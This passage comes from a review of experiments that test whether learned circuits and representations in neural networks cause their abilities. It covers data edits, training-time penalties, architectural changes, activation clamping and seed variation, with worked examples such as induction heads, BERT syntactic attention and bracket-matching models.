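The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of months, which should have destroyed the circle if it came from those co-occurrences. Their abstract describes the change as the removal of all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they instead set every entry of *M* for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts, and recomputed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. Editing *M* is close to retraining for a word embedding model, because the model learns only from how often pairs of words co-occur. They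 did not retrain a language model, which learns from far more than pairs.

The order of the months can be learned without counting how often they occur near each other, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Two winter months have similar relations to hundreds of such words, and this similarity alone places them near each other. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so the result is not the failed test of necessity it first appears to be.

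The paper formalizes this with a model in which each seasonal word is tied to a particular time of year. How often two such words co-occur then depends only on the interval between their times. The yearly wave strengthens as the number of seasonal words grows, while the effect of changing the months' own entries stays fixed, so with enough seasonal words the edit has little effect.

The null result therefore refutes the narrow claim that the circle comes from text that mentions two months together, but not the broader claim that it comes from co-occurrence statistics, because most of those statistics remained. The broader claim is still testable, because it rules out some results. Karkada and colleagues found that the twelve months together with ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle from the edited table, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the idealised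 theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would also reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would vanish.

A retraining experiment could refute the broader claim only if it removed seasonal information from all of the text. Replacing every month with a random one, as Fu and colleagues did with numbers, would come close. If a language model trained on that text still arranged the months in a circle, co-occurrence could not explain the circle.

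In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove that the same reasoning applies to any family of words whose co-occurrences stay the same under some group of rearrangements. Their main example is the 24 major and minor chords, which musicians can transpose (shift up or down) or invert (mirror, which turns major into minor). In 371 chorales by Bach, a table that stays the same under both operations accounts for 82% of the variation in how chords co-occur. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order called the circle of fifths. The embeddings match this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

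For stars and constellations, the theory predicts a sphere with ripples of higher order, and Storan and colleagues found these in the internal states of five of the seven language models they examined. Their evidence that text is the source is weaker. They computed embeddings from four astronomy books, and the sphere was recognisable but blurred in these embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects). They chose the four books from 24 because objects close together in the sky also tended to co-occur in them. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such tendency. This evidence comes from comparing books, not from retraining a model on altered text. The theory also covers only families of words that already have a symmetry.

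### Grammar without examples

Linguists have also encountered the redundancy of text when retraining models. English allows the unusual phrase "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked whether a model can learn this construction without seeing it. Their corpus has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. They found the construction in 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances, then trained transformers from scratch with and without these utterances, using three seeds for each condition.

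The test consisted of 2,027 new sentences that people find acceptable, each with four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". A model had to score the good version above all four, which guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time. The score measures how probable the phrase is in context relative to the frequencies of its words, so differences in word frequency between corpora do not distort it. Models trained on the full corpus were right on about 70% of the sentences, and models that had seen no examples were right on 47%.

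Misra and Mahowald may have missed a few examples of the construction in their search, so they checked how much these could matter. They replaced the construction with an ungrammatical order, like "five beautiful a days", in some or all of the utterances. A few hundred examples of the wrong order made almost no difference. Even when every replacement used the wrong order, models learned it less well (37%) than the correct construction (43%), which was absent from their training text. Something else in English must therefore help models learn the correct construction.

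As with the months, removing the direct evidence left much of the indirect evidence in place. Misra and Mahowald then removed the indirect evidence, one kind at a time. Removing phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural quantity as a single thing, made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Making numerals as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" also had a large effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which seem most closely related to the construction, had almost no effect.

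They topped up each corpus with other text so that all models were trained on the same number of tokens. Removing 571,874 random utterances, as many as the largest targeted removal, did less harm than removing the kinds of phrase that mattered, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result. However, this part of the study measured only the probability the models assigned to the correct sentences, not whether it was still higher than the probability they assigned to the corrupted ones.

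All of these experiments measure behaviour. Misra and Mahowald did not look for a circuit, so the experiments identify text that the ability depends on but not the components that provide it.

### In-context learning and parallel phrases

Researchers have linked a circuit called the induction head to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the training text that this ability depends on. Web pages rarely contain lists of worked examples, but they often contain pairs of phrases built on the same pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a few lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure.

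To find these pairs automatically, they adjusted the weights of GPT-2 small by one training step on earlier phrases and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later one:

strength = log *p*(later token, after the step) − log *p*(later token, before the step)

When the strength was high, the researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They trained GPT-2 models on the altered text, in four sizes from 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew".

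Accuracy above chance fell by 51% on average across the four model sizes. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by only 1.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on each task, models trained on the two kinds of altered text reached nearly equal accuracy, so the models could still do the tasks but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

Exact repetition is only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues left the pairs that end in the same two tokens intact and damaged the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38%, and by 82% on a task that only required copying the input. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads depend less on how often text repeats itself than on how well earlier text predicts what follows.

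Chen and colleagues could not afford to train models from scratch, so they continued training models that could already learn in context. This is an important weakness compared with full retraining. Putting random tokens exactly where an earlier phrase would have helped it predict the text teaches such a model to stop relying on earlier phrases, so the drop may show how to suppress the ability rather than what it needs in order to form. The effect also looks smaller in larger models. Accuracy above chance fell by about half in GPT-2 medium (from 34.8 to 16.7 points) and by 38% in the largest model (from 38.7 to 24.0).

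Like Misra and Mahowald, Chen and colleagues measured only behaviour. They suggest that models may use induction heads to predict parallel structures, but they did not check whether the heads weakened along with the ability. Training new models on the altered text and tracking their prefix-matching scores would test that.

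## Changing the objective, the architecture or the activations during training

Removing one regularity from natural text seldom removes everything a model could learn it from, because the text contains so much indirect evidence. Experimenters can also test a circuit by leaving the text unchanged and intervening on the circuit during training. They penalise a structure, build it into the network or fix it at a chosen value, then check whether the model still acquires the ability that the structure supposedly supports.

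Changing the objective, the architecture or the activations during training tests a different claim from changing the data. To test whether repetition gives rise to induction heads, an experimenter can remove repeats from the training text. Blocking the heads during training but keeping the repeats tests whether a model can learn to exploit repetition without them. If it can, the task does not require induction heads, even if ordinary training reliably produces them.

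In the notation *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*), the data stays the same and the experimenter changes *L* or *A*. The simplest version adds a term to the objective:

*L′* = *L* + λ*R*

where *R* measures how much of the structure the model has. Training minimises *L′*, so a positive λ pushes the structure down and a negative λ pushes it up.

A network trained with a penalty on a component can learn a substitute for it throughout training. A network whose component is ablated after training has no chance to adapt, so it may fail only because it had learned to work with that component. However, the penalty changes every training step and may affect much more than its target.

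### Attention between grammatically related words

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied parallel phrases) applied this design to BERT, a masked language model, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). BERT reads a passage in which 15% of the tokens are hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides.

Grammarians describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a small cat", "small" depends on "cat", and "cat" depends on "chased". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one type of link, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. To measure this, Chen and colleagues took the word that shares the most attention with a given word as the head's prediction of its partner. For each type of link, they counted how many of the best head's predictions agreed with a standard grammatical analysis.

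In ordinary training, this score jumps after about 20,000 steps, during a steep fall in the loss. Grammatical ability improves abruptly soon afterwards. The test of grammar has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The model must assign a higher probability to the correct sentence, and guessing would get 50% right.

The order of events suggests that the attention makes the grammar possible, but something else could cause both. There was also reason to doubt the link because, among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar.

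Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

*L*(*x*) = *L*_MLM(*x*) + λ × the sum of γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all grammatically linked pairs

γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = max α*ᵢⱼ* + max α*ⱼᵢ*

*L*_MLM is the ordinary error in predicting hidden words. α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention from word *i* to word *j*, and each maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. If the strongest attention from "small" to "cat" is 0.9 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, γ is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. This pair adds 0.0012 to the loss when λ = 0.001 and subtracts 0.0012 when λ = −0.001. The amount is small, but an input of 512 tokens contains hundreds of such pairs.

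The text, the architecture and the optimiser stayed the same. The results are averages over three seeds for each setting.

| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

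Suppression reduced grammatical accuracy by 7 points after 100,000 steps and by 13 points after 300,000. Chen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the attention is necessary for grammatical ability. With 62% accuracy at 300,000 steps, the suppressed models still had about half of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of what they had lost. The later figures are also noisy, with standard errors of 5 points for both the ordinary and the suppressed models, so the 13-point gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference.

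Promoting attention to grammatical neighbours made the jump in that attention happen earlier, and the improvement in grammar still came after it. This is better evidence than the original order of events because the experimenters changed when the supposed cause occurred. But increasing this attention did not produce clearly better grammar by the end of training, and it made the models considerably worse at predicting words.

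The penalty may also have suppressed more than grammatical attention. Linked words usually stand close together, so penalizing attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models did pay less attention to the nearest words. Their loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and they then became better at using long stretches of context. Chen and colleagues describe this as an alternative strategy that competes with grammatical attention.

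Some of the damage to grammar could therefore come from the loss of local context. Penalizing attention between words that are equally close but not linked would show how much. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be a structure closely associated with the one they measured.

The models with brief suppression support the idea of competition. They were slightly better than ordinary models at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. Models did worst when the experimenters lifted the penalty in the middle of the switch to the alternative strategy, so an experimenter who turns a penalty on or off during training also has to consider what else the model is learning at that moment.

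The suppressed models kept improving at predicting hidden words without grammatical attention, so the task does not strictly require it. But none of the substitutes they learned worked as well for grammar.

### Neurons that respond to one class of picture

Naomi Saphra's example of neurons that respond to a single class, such as cats, comes from earlier experiments of the same kind. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked whether image classifiers need these neurons. Ablation experiments had produced conflicting results.

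Leavitt and Morcos measured a neuron's selectivity as

*SI* = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_rest is its average activation for all the others, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

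Because the index changes smoothly with the network's weights, it can go straight into the objective:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α suppresses selectivity, and a positive α promotes it. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting.

| Network and image set | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
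|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 20-fold | −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

Networks evidently learn far more selectivity than they need. Promoting selectivity was harmful at every strength tested, and with α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell from about 52% to 25%.

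When training penalizes selectivity in single neurons, the network could still spread a selective response over several neurons, so that no single one looks selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. The sums remained more selective than the single neurons, so some selectivity may have survived in this form, but the networks had not just shifted all of it from single neurons to weighted sums.

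In ResNet18, accuracy rose when the penalty reduced the neurons' selectivity. Biderman and colleagues write in their review of this work that selective neurons damaged performance, which is true of that network. In the other two networks, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, which shows only that most of the selectivity was unnecessary.

### What "vestigial" means

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for why classifiers would learn selective neurons if they do not need them. They suggest that the neurons are vestigial, meaning that they do useful work early in training and remain after the network has largely stopped relying on them. An unneeded neuron could instead be a spandrel, the biologists' word for a side effect that never had a function. Chen and colleagues give the human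 chin as a possible example. Calling a neuron vestigial therefore requires evidence that it helped early on, as well as evidence that it matters little later.

Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger classifier, over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers within the first epoch, and much of the rise came in the first 2,000 batches of images. Over the next few epochs, it fell to a lower level in the early and middle layers and settled there, but it stayed high in the last block of layers.

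Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later. But ablating randomly chosen neurons did even more damage at every stage, so this evidence shows only that the selective neurons mattered more early in training than they did later.

The penalty gave a clearer result. Applying it with α = −20 to the early and middle layers from the start of training made accuracy much lower throughout, but applying it from the fifth epoch onward left accuracy almost normal. Starting it after the first, second, third or fourth epoch also made little difference, so the sensitive period falls in the first epoch. These results fit both parts of the definition.

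Other results make it less certain that the network needs an early burst of selectivity. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network caught up by epoch 20, even though it had gone without selective neurons during the whole sensitive period. The burst may have come later, after the penalty was removed. The lasting harm came from a penalty that started early and continued throughout training.

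The penalty was also very strong. An average selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9). Setting α = −1 from the start had hardly any effect, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild suppression is harmless. Promoting selectivity in the first epochs also did harm, and Ranadive and colleagues conclude from this that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity. Alternatively, any large disturbance of the objective in the first epoch may be harmful. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by applying an equally strong penalty to a property unrelated to classes.

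Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selectivity arises because a deep network behaves almost like a single linear layer when training begins. The states of early and late layers were very similar in the first epochs. All layers could then learn the same crude class detectors, and the early layers would take on other functions once the network became less linear. If so, the selective neurons in the early layers result from how the network starts to learn rather than from what the task requires.

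### Building part of an induction head into the architecture

Experimenters can also make a structure easier to form. An induction head normally needs two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

new key(*t*) = σ(*a*) × key(*t*) + (1 − σ(*a*)) × key(*t* − 1)

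The model learns the number *a* for each head, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the new key at C contains part of the key of the first B. The query at the second B can match that part directly, so the head can attend to C without relying on another layer.

Olsson and colleagues kept the training text and the objective the same and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this advantage grows abruptly early in training, at about the time induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models do not show this change. With the blended keys, one-layer models did show it, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

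The experiment links the abrupt change to something more specific than depth or the amount of training, because the change moved when the experimenters made one computation easier. But blended keys help with any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. For instance, a head could use them to tell "York" after "New" from "York" on its own, which might improve predictions without an induction head. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the circuit is necessary, since it made the circuit easier to learn but did not prevent any model that could otherwise have learned it from doing so.

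### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote chosen activations with the values that a perfect version of one part of the circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned with those values in place.

In their small task, the model sees a picture of a handwritten character with a label, a second picture with a different label, and then a character that matches one of the two. It has to give the matching character's label. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising which label belongs to a character doesn't help. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no other components.

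In ordinary training, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in its context. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer became induction heads to some degree.

The task does not require so many heads, but the extra ones speed up learning. In the finished model, ablating any one head other than the strongest made almost no difference. Accuracy was still about 98% without the strongest head, and also about 98% with only the strongest head. Singh and colleagues then trained new models in which only one second-layer head was active throughout training. They tried this with each of the eight heads, and every model learned the task, although more slowly than the full model.

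To find out why the circuit forms so abruptly, Singh and colleagues worked with a single head in the second layer and clamped different parts of the circuit.

| What the experimenters supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | a plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
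| the full output of the previous-token head | matching and copying | a plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | the previous-token head and matching | a short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| the previous-token head and matching | copying | smoothly |
| the previous-token head and copying | matching | almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head, matching and copying have to develop together. Matching here means finding the earlier character that is the same as the last one, and copying means passing that character's label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that copying was the easy part. Learning was smooth or nearly smooth only when the model had just one of the three parts left to learn.

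A toy model shows why learning parts together leads to a plateau. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, *a* × *b* × *c*, which training should bring to 1, and suppose all three start at 0.1. The loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², and the push on *a* in each step is proportional to

(1 − *abc*) × *bc* = 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

Improving any one of *a*, *b* and *c* hardly reduces the loss while the other two are small, so all three grow very slowly at first. Once they have grown a little, they speed up one another's growth and the loss falls quickly. If the experimenter clamps *b* and *c* at 1, the push on *a* is 0.9 from the start, about 90 times as strong as without the clamp. The push then shrinks steadily as *a* approaches its target, so the loss falls smoothly without a plateau.

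Saphra's less demanding proposal, to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, would not have revealed this. Singh and colleagues took saved checkpoints of an ordinary run, supplied perfect matching in each, and measured how well the model could copy. Copying also appeared suddenly in this test. Ordinary training does little to improve the model's copying until the model can find the right label, so the checkpoints show when copying improved but not that the improvement depended on finding the label first.

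Clamping has side effects. The obvious method is to freeze first-layer weights taken from a finished model. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the second layer learned much faster if the weights came from a model with the same random seed. Two models can store the same information in different directions of their internal states, and a second layer that starts from other random weights has to learn those directions first. The researchers therefore fixed activations instead of weights.

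Even so, some of their clamps made the task easier. When they supplied the output of the previous-token head, they kept it separate from the rest of the model's internal state, whereas an ordinary second layer has to disentangle the two. The clamp on copying ruled out every label that was not in the prompt, so the model could skip the stage in which it normally learns to ignore them. Clamping all eight first-layer heads to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of them normally help with copying. The plateau lengths in the table therefore depend partly on how the researchers built each clamp. The contrast between smooth and abrupt learning is safer evidence, because the toy model predicts it.

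A model can succeed at this task only by using its prompt, so training favored something like an induction head in all the models. The clamps show why that learning was slow and sudden. They can also show which part of the circuit a change in the data delays, since a greater variety of characters slowed the matching and a greater variety of labels slowed the copying.

Later work suggests a weaker connection between induction heads and in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, which reported that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise that task in their weights. A model may therefore need the heads to acquire an ability but use something else for it later. An experiment that blocks a structure throughout training cannot distinguish between a structure needed to acquire an ability and one needed to keep using it.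 The experimenter has to vary when the block begins and ends, as Ranadive and colleagues did.

### The same sentences under different objectives

Another option is to replace the objective and see which structures still develop. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this for grammar in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions, such as "The bird is hungry" into "Is the bird hungry?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The bird that can sing is hungry", which the linear rule turns into "Can the bird that sing is hungry?"

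Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on the same examples with several objectives. The examples fitted two rules, and the models were tested on sentences that fitted only one of them. In language modelling, the model predicts every token of the statement and the question. Other objectives have it predict only the question, a label or a missing word. Only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule.

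Changing the objective can therefore lead a model to learn a different rule, even with the same examples and architecture. But a model that also has to predict the statements receives more feedback from each example and has to learn how statements are built, which may be how it learns the hierarchy. The result does not show whether the different rule comes from the form of the objective or from this additional learning. One way to find out would be to train a model to predict the statements in one phase and the questions in another.

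Ahuja and colleagues mainly measured behaviour, but they also found by pruning that a single trained network can contain smaller networks that follow different rules. Changing the objective may therefore affect which of these rules the whole network ends up following. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular ways of generalising to new sentences. Adding a penalty on those patterns, in the style of Chen and colleagues, would test whether the models need them.

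### Grid cells and the definition of the task

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about grid cells. These are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire whenever the animal is at one of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups had trained artificial networks on path integration, which means keeping track of position using only information about one's own movements. Some units in these networks developed grid-like patterns, which seemed to show that the brain has grid cells because path integration requires them.

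Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested that inference in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks on path integration and varied the architecture, the settings and the format in which the network had to output its position. Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units, and whether a network developed them depended heavily on the output format.

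A network can output its position as two coordinates or through artificial place cells, each of which should be active near one location. Grid-like units appeared when the experimenters used place cells with an active centre and a ring of suppression around it, and chose a suitable width for them. This shape favours waves of a certain length, which the units reproduce. The circle of months has a related explanation.

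Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came from these choices and not from path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They argued that grids appear reliably under the targets and constraints their earlier theory had specified, and are absent under others. They counted the many networks without grids as confirmation of the theory, because it does not predict grids in every network that tracks its position.

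Both sides accept that the form in which a network reports its position matters, so they dispute fewer facts than the titles suggest. They disagree largely about what belongs to the task. The place cells are part of the objective *L*, because they define the errors that training reduces. The grids therefore reflect the task if it is to predict the activity of such place cells, but not if it is only to know where one is, since thousands of networks managed that without grids. The explanation of grid cells in animals then depends on whether the brain learns from signals with the required shape, which nobody can find out by training more artificial networks.

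## Repeating the same training run with different random seeds

The dispute over grid cells drew on thousands of trained networks. Experiments on circuits usually involve far fewer, and some train only one model per condition. A single model is weak evidence, however thoroughly it is tested, because changing only the seed can change what a network learns.

A model that answers 1,000 test questions supplies 1,000 answers but only one training run. If a condition has *R* runs and each run answers *N* questions of its own, the variance of the condition's average score is

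σ²_run / *R* + σ²_answer / (*R* × *N*)

Measured accuracy is uncertain both because seeds differ and because the test questions are a random sample. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 10 points and accuracy is near 50%, so that the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is 50 points. One run with 1,000 questions then gives a standard error of 10.1 points, and using 100,000 questions only lowers it to 10.0. Ten runs with 100 questions each also produce 1,000 answers, but they lower the standard error to 3.5. The unit of observation is therefore the training run. Biologists call it pseudoreplication when someone counts ten measurements of one animal as ten animals, and it is easy to make the same mistake by counting test examples as independent observations.

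### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which the seed has plenty of room to matter. They trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*, in a string of length *n*. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

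counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*

Under the nesting rule, no bracket may close before one has opened. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a network can reach 100% accuracy with either. Li and colleagues kept strings with equal counts in the wrong order for testing, and these satisfy only the counting rule.

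| String | Open minus closed, so far | Counting | Nesting | First bracket opens | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | yes | training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | invalid | invalid | yes | training |
| `))()` | −1, −2, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | no | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | yes | testing |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | no | testing |

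The score is the share of 1,000 such test strings that a model classifies as invalid. It is 0% for a model that counts and 100% for one that checks nesting.

Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, pairing five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind it had trained on.

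The models differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six models, or 24%, scored exactly 0%. Sixty-one of these had one layer and the other five had three. Another 28 models scored at least 90%, of which 15 had two layers and 13 had three. Only three models in the population classified every test string as invalid.

A third group of 18 one-layer models scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers, so they weren't guessing at random. They called a test string valid if it began with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have a vestigial circuit, which they suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had also scored about 55% earlier in training.

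When runs split between two rules, their average score may not describe any of them. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the mean is 50%, even though each run consistently follows one rule. Experimenters should therefore plot every run and report how many follow each rule.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, roughly 130 of the 180 models with two or three layers had intermediate scores. Of the rest, 28 scored at least 90%, 20 three-layer models scored below 10%, and about 2% of the two-layer models scored below 20%. These counts suggest something weaker than the view that following a rule is all or nothing, which Li and colleagues also take the clusters to support. The clusters come from a type of plot that places similar models together and can make groups look more separate than they are.

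### What moved the proportion

Depth had the largest effect. None of the one-layer models learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay favoured counting in models with one or three layers and nesting in models with two. All the two-layer runs with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference. LSTMs, the older recurrent design, all scored above 60% on the same task, so none of them learned to count. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, later shifted the proportion by changing which strings the models trained on.

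The random seed also affected the score. Initial weights and data order had effects of similar size, and in the most extreme cases, changing only one of them moved the score by more than 90 points. An experimenter who trained only one model per condition could therefore have found a difference that large between two identical conditions.

The 15 runs per combination are not fully independent, since each set of initial weights is used in three runs and each data order in five. If the initial weights largely decided the outcome, there would be closer to five independent observations. This crossed design is useful for finding out which source of chance matters, but drawing new initial weights and a new data order for every run is better for comparing two conditions.

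### Predicting a run's rule from its attention

The models' internals might show which rule they learned, which their behaviour on training strings cannot. Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end of each string back to its brackets. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones (such as the third position in `())(`) from all other positions, and did so on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both kinds of position.

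Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the test strings. However, 32% of the models that scored above 50% had no such head.

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the nesting models in runs they had not used to fit the predictor. The figures below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

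| Predictor | Training settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column overstates how well all three predictors work, because a third of the models have one layer and none of these learned nesting. When the settings were familiar, they were a better predictor than the model's internals. But attention, unlike the settings, can distinguish two runs that differ only in their seed. In every multilayer setting where scores fell on both sides of 50%, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no better than the bottom quarter of the models with one.

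A head that predicts the rule does not necessarily implement it. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. After this ablation, models with heads that always attended to violations scored lower on the test strings, as expected if those heads implement nesting. But most hierarchical heads were of a type that attends to violations only when the whole string has too many closing brackets. Models whose heads behaved this way on the test strings scored higher after the ablation, so these heads had been interfering with the rule they predict. On ordinary strings, the ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, so testing on those strings alone would have suggested that the heads hardly matter.

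The study's second population was 79 models that turn statements into questions, the task that Ahuja and colleagues used to compare objectives. The models differed essentially only in their seeds. In 59 of them, an early head attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb, which the hierarchical rule moves to the front. Of these 59 models, 76% preferred the hierarchical rule, accounting for 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models (67%) preferred the rule, so finding the head raises the estimated chance that a model prefers it only from 67% to 76%. The head's absence is more informative, since about 8 of the 20 models without it (40%) preferred the rule. Ablating the heads had almost no effect.

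### When the mix of sentences makes training erratic

The question-forming models came from a training procedure that Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used in *Sometimes I am a Tree* to study how data affects which rule a model learns. Earlier work had attributed the choice of rule to the architecture or the training objective. Qin and colleagues varied the data and trained models with 50 random seeds on each version.

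They compared two kinds of sentence. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end ("The bird watches the dog that can sing"). In a centre-embedded one, it interrupts the main clause and separates the subject from its verb ("The bird that can sing is hungry"). Training the models to turn centre-embedded statements into questions would reveal which auxiliary has to move, so these statements appeared only in a second task, in which the models copied them unchanged.

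None of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all right-branching or when there was no copying task. Models that copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured the rule. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 100% throughout.

Mixtures changed how much the runs varied as well as which rule they favoured. To measure how erratic a run was, Qin and colleagues tested it every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

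total variation = (1/|*T*|) × the sum, over all tests *t*, of |accuracy(*t*) − accuracy(*t* − 1)|

Over 300,000 steps, a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 points, while a run that swings by 30 points between successive tests has a total variation of 30 points. With every data mixture, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% on questions that distinguish the rules. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some stable runs settled on one rule and some on the other. Other runs never settled, and this happened more often with mixed data than with data dominated by one kind of sentence.

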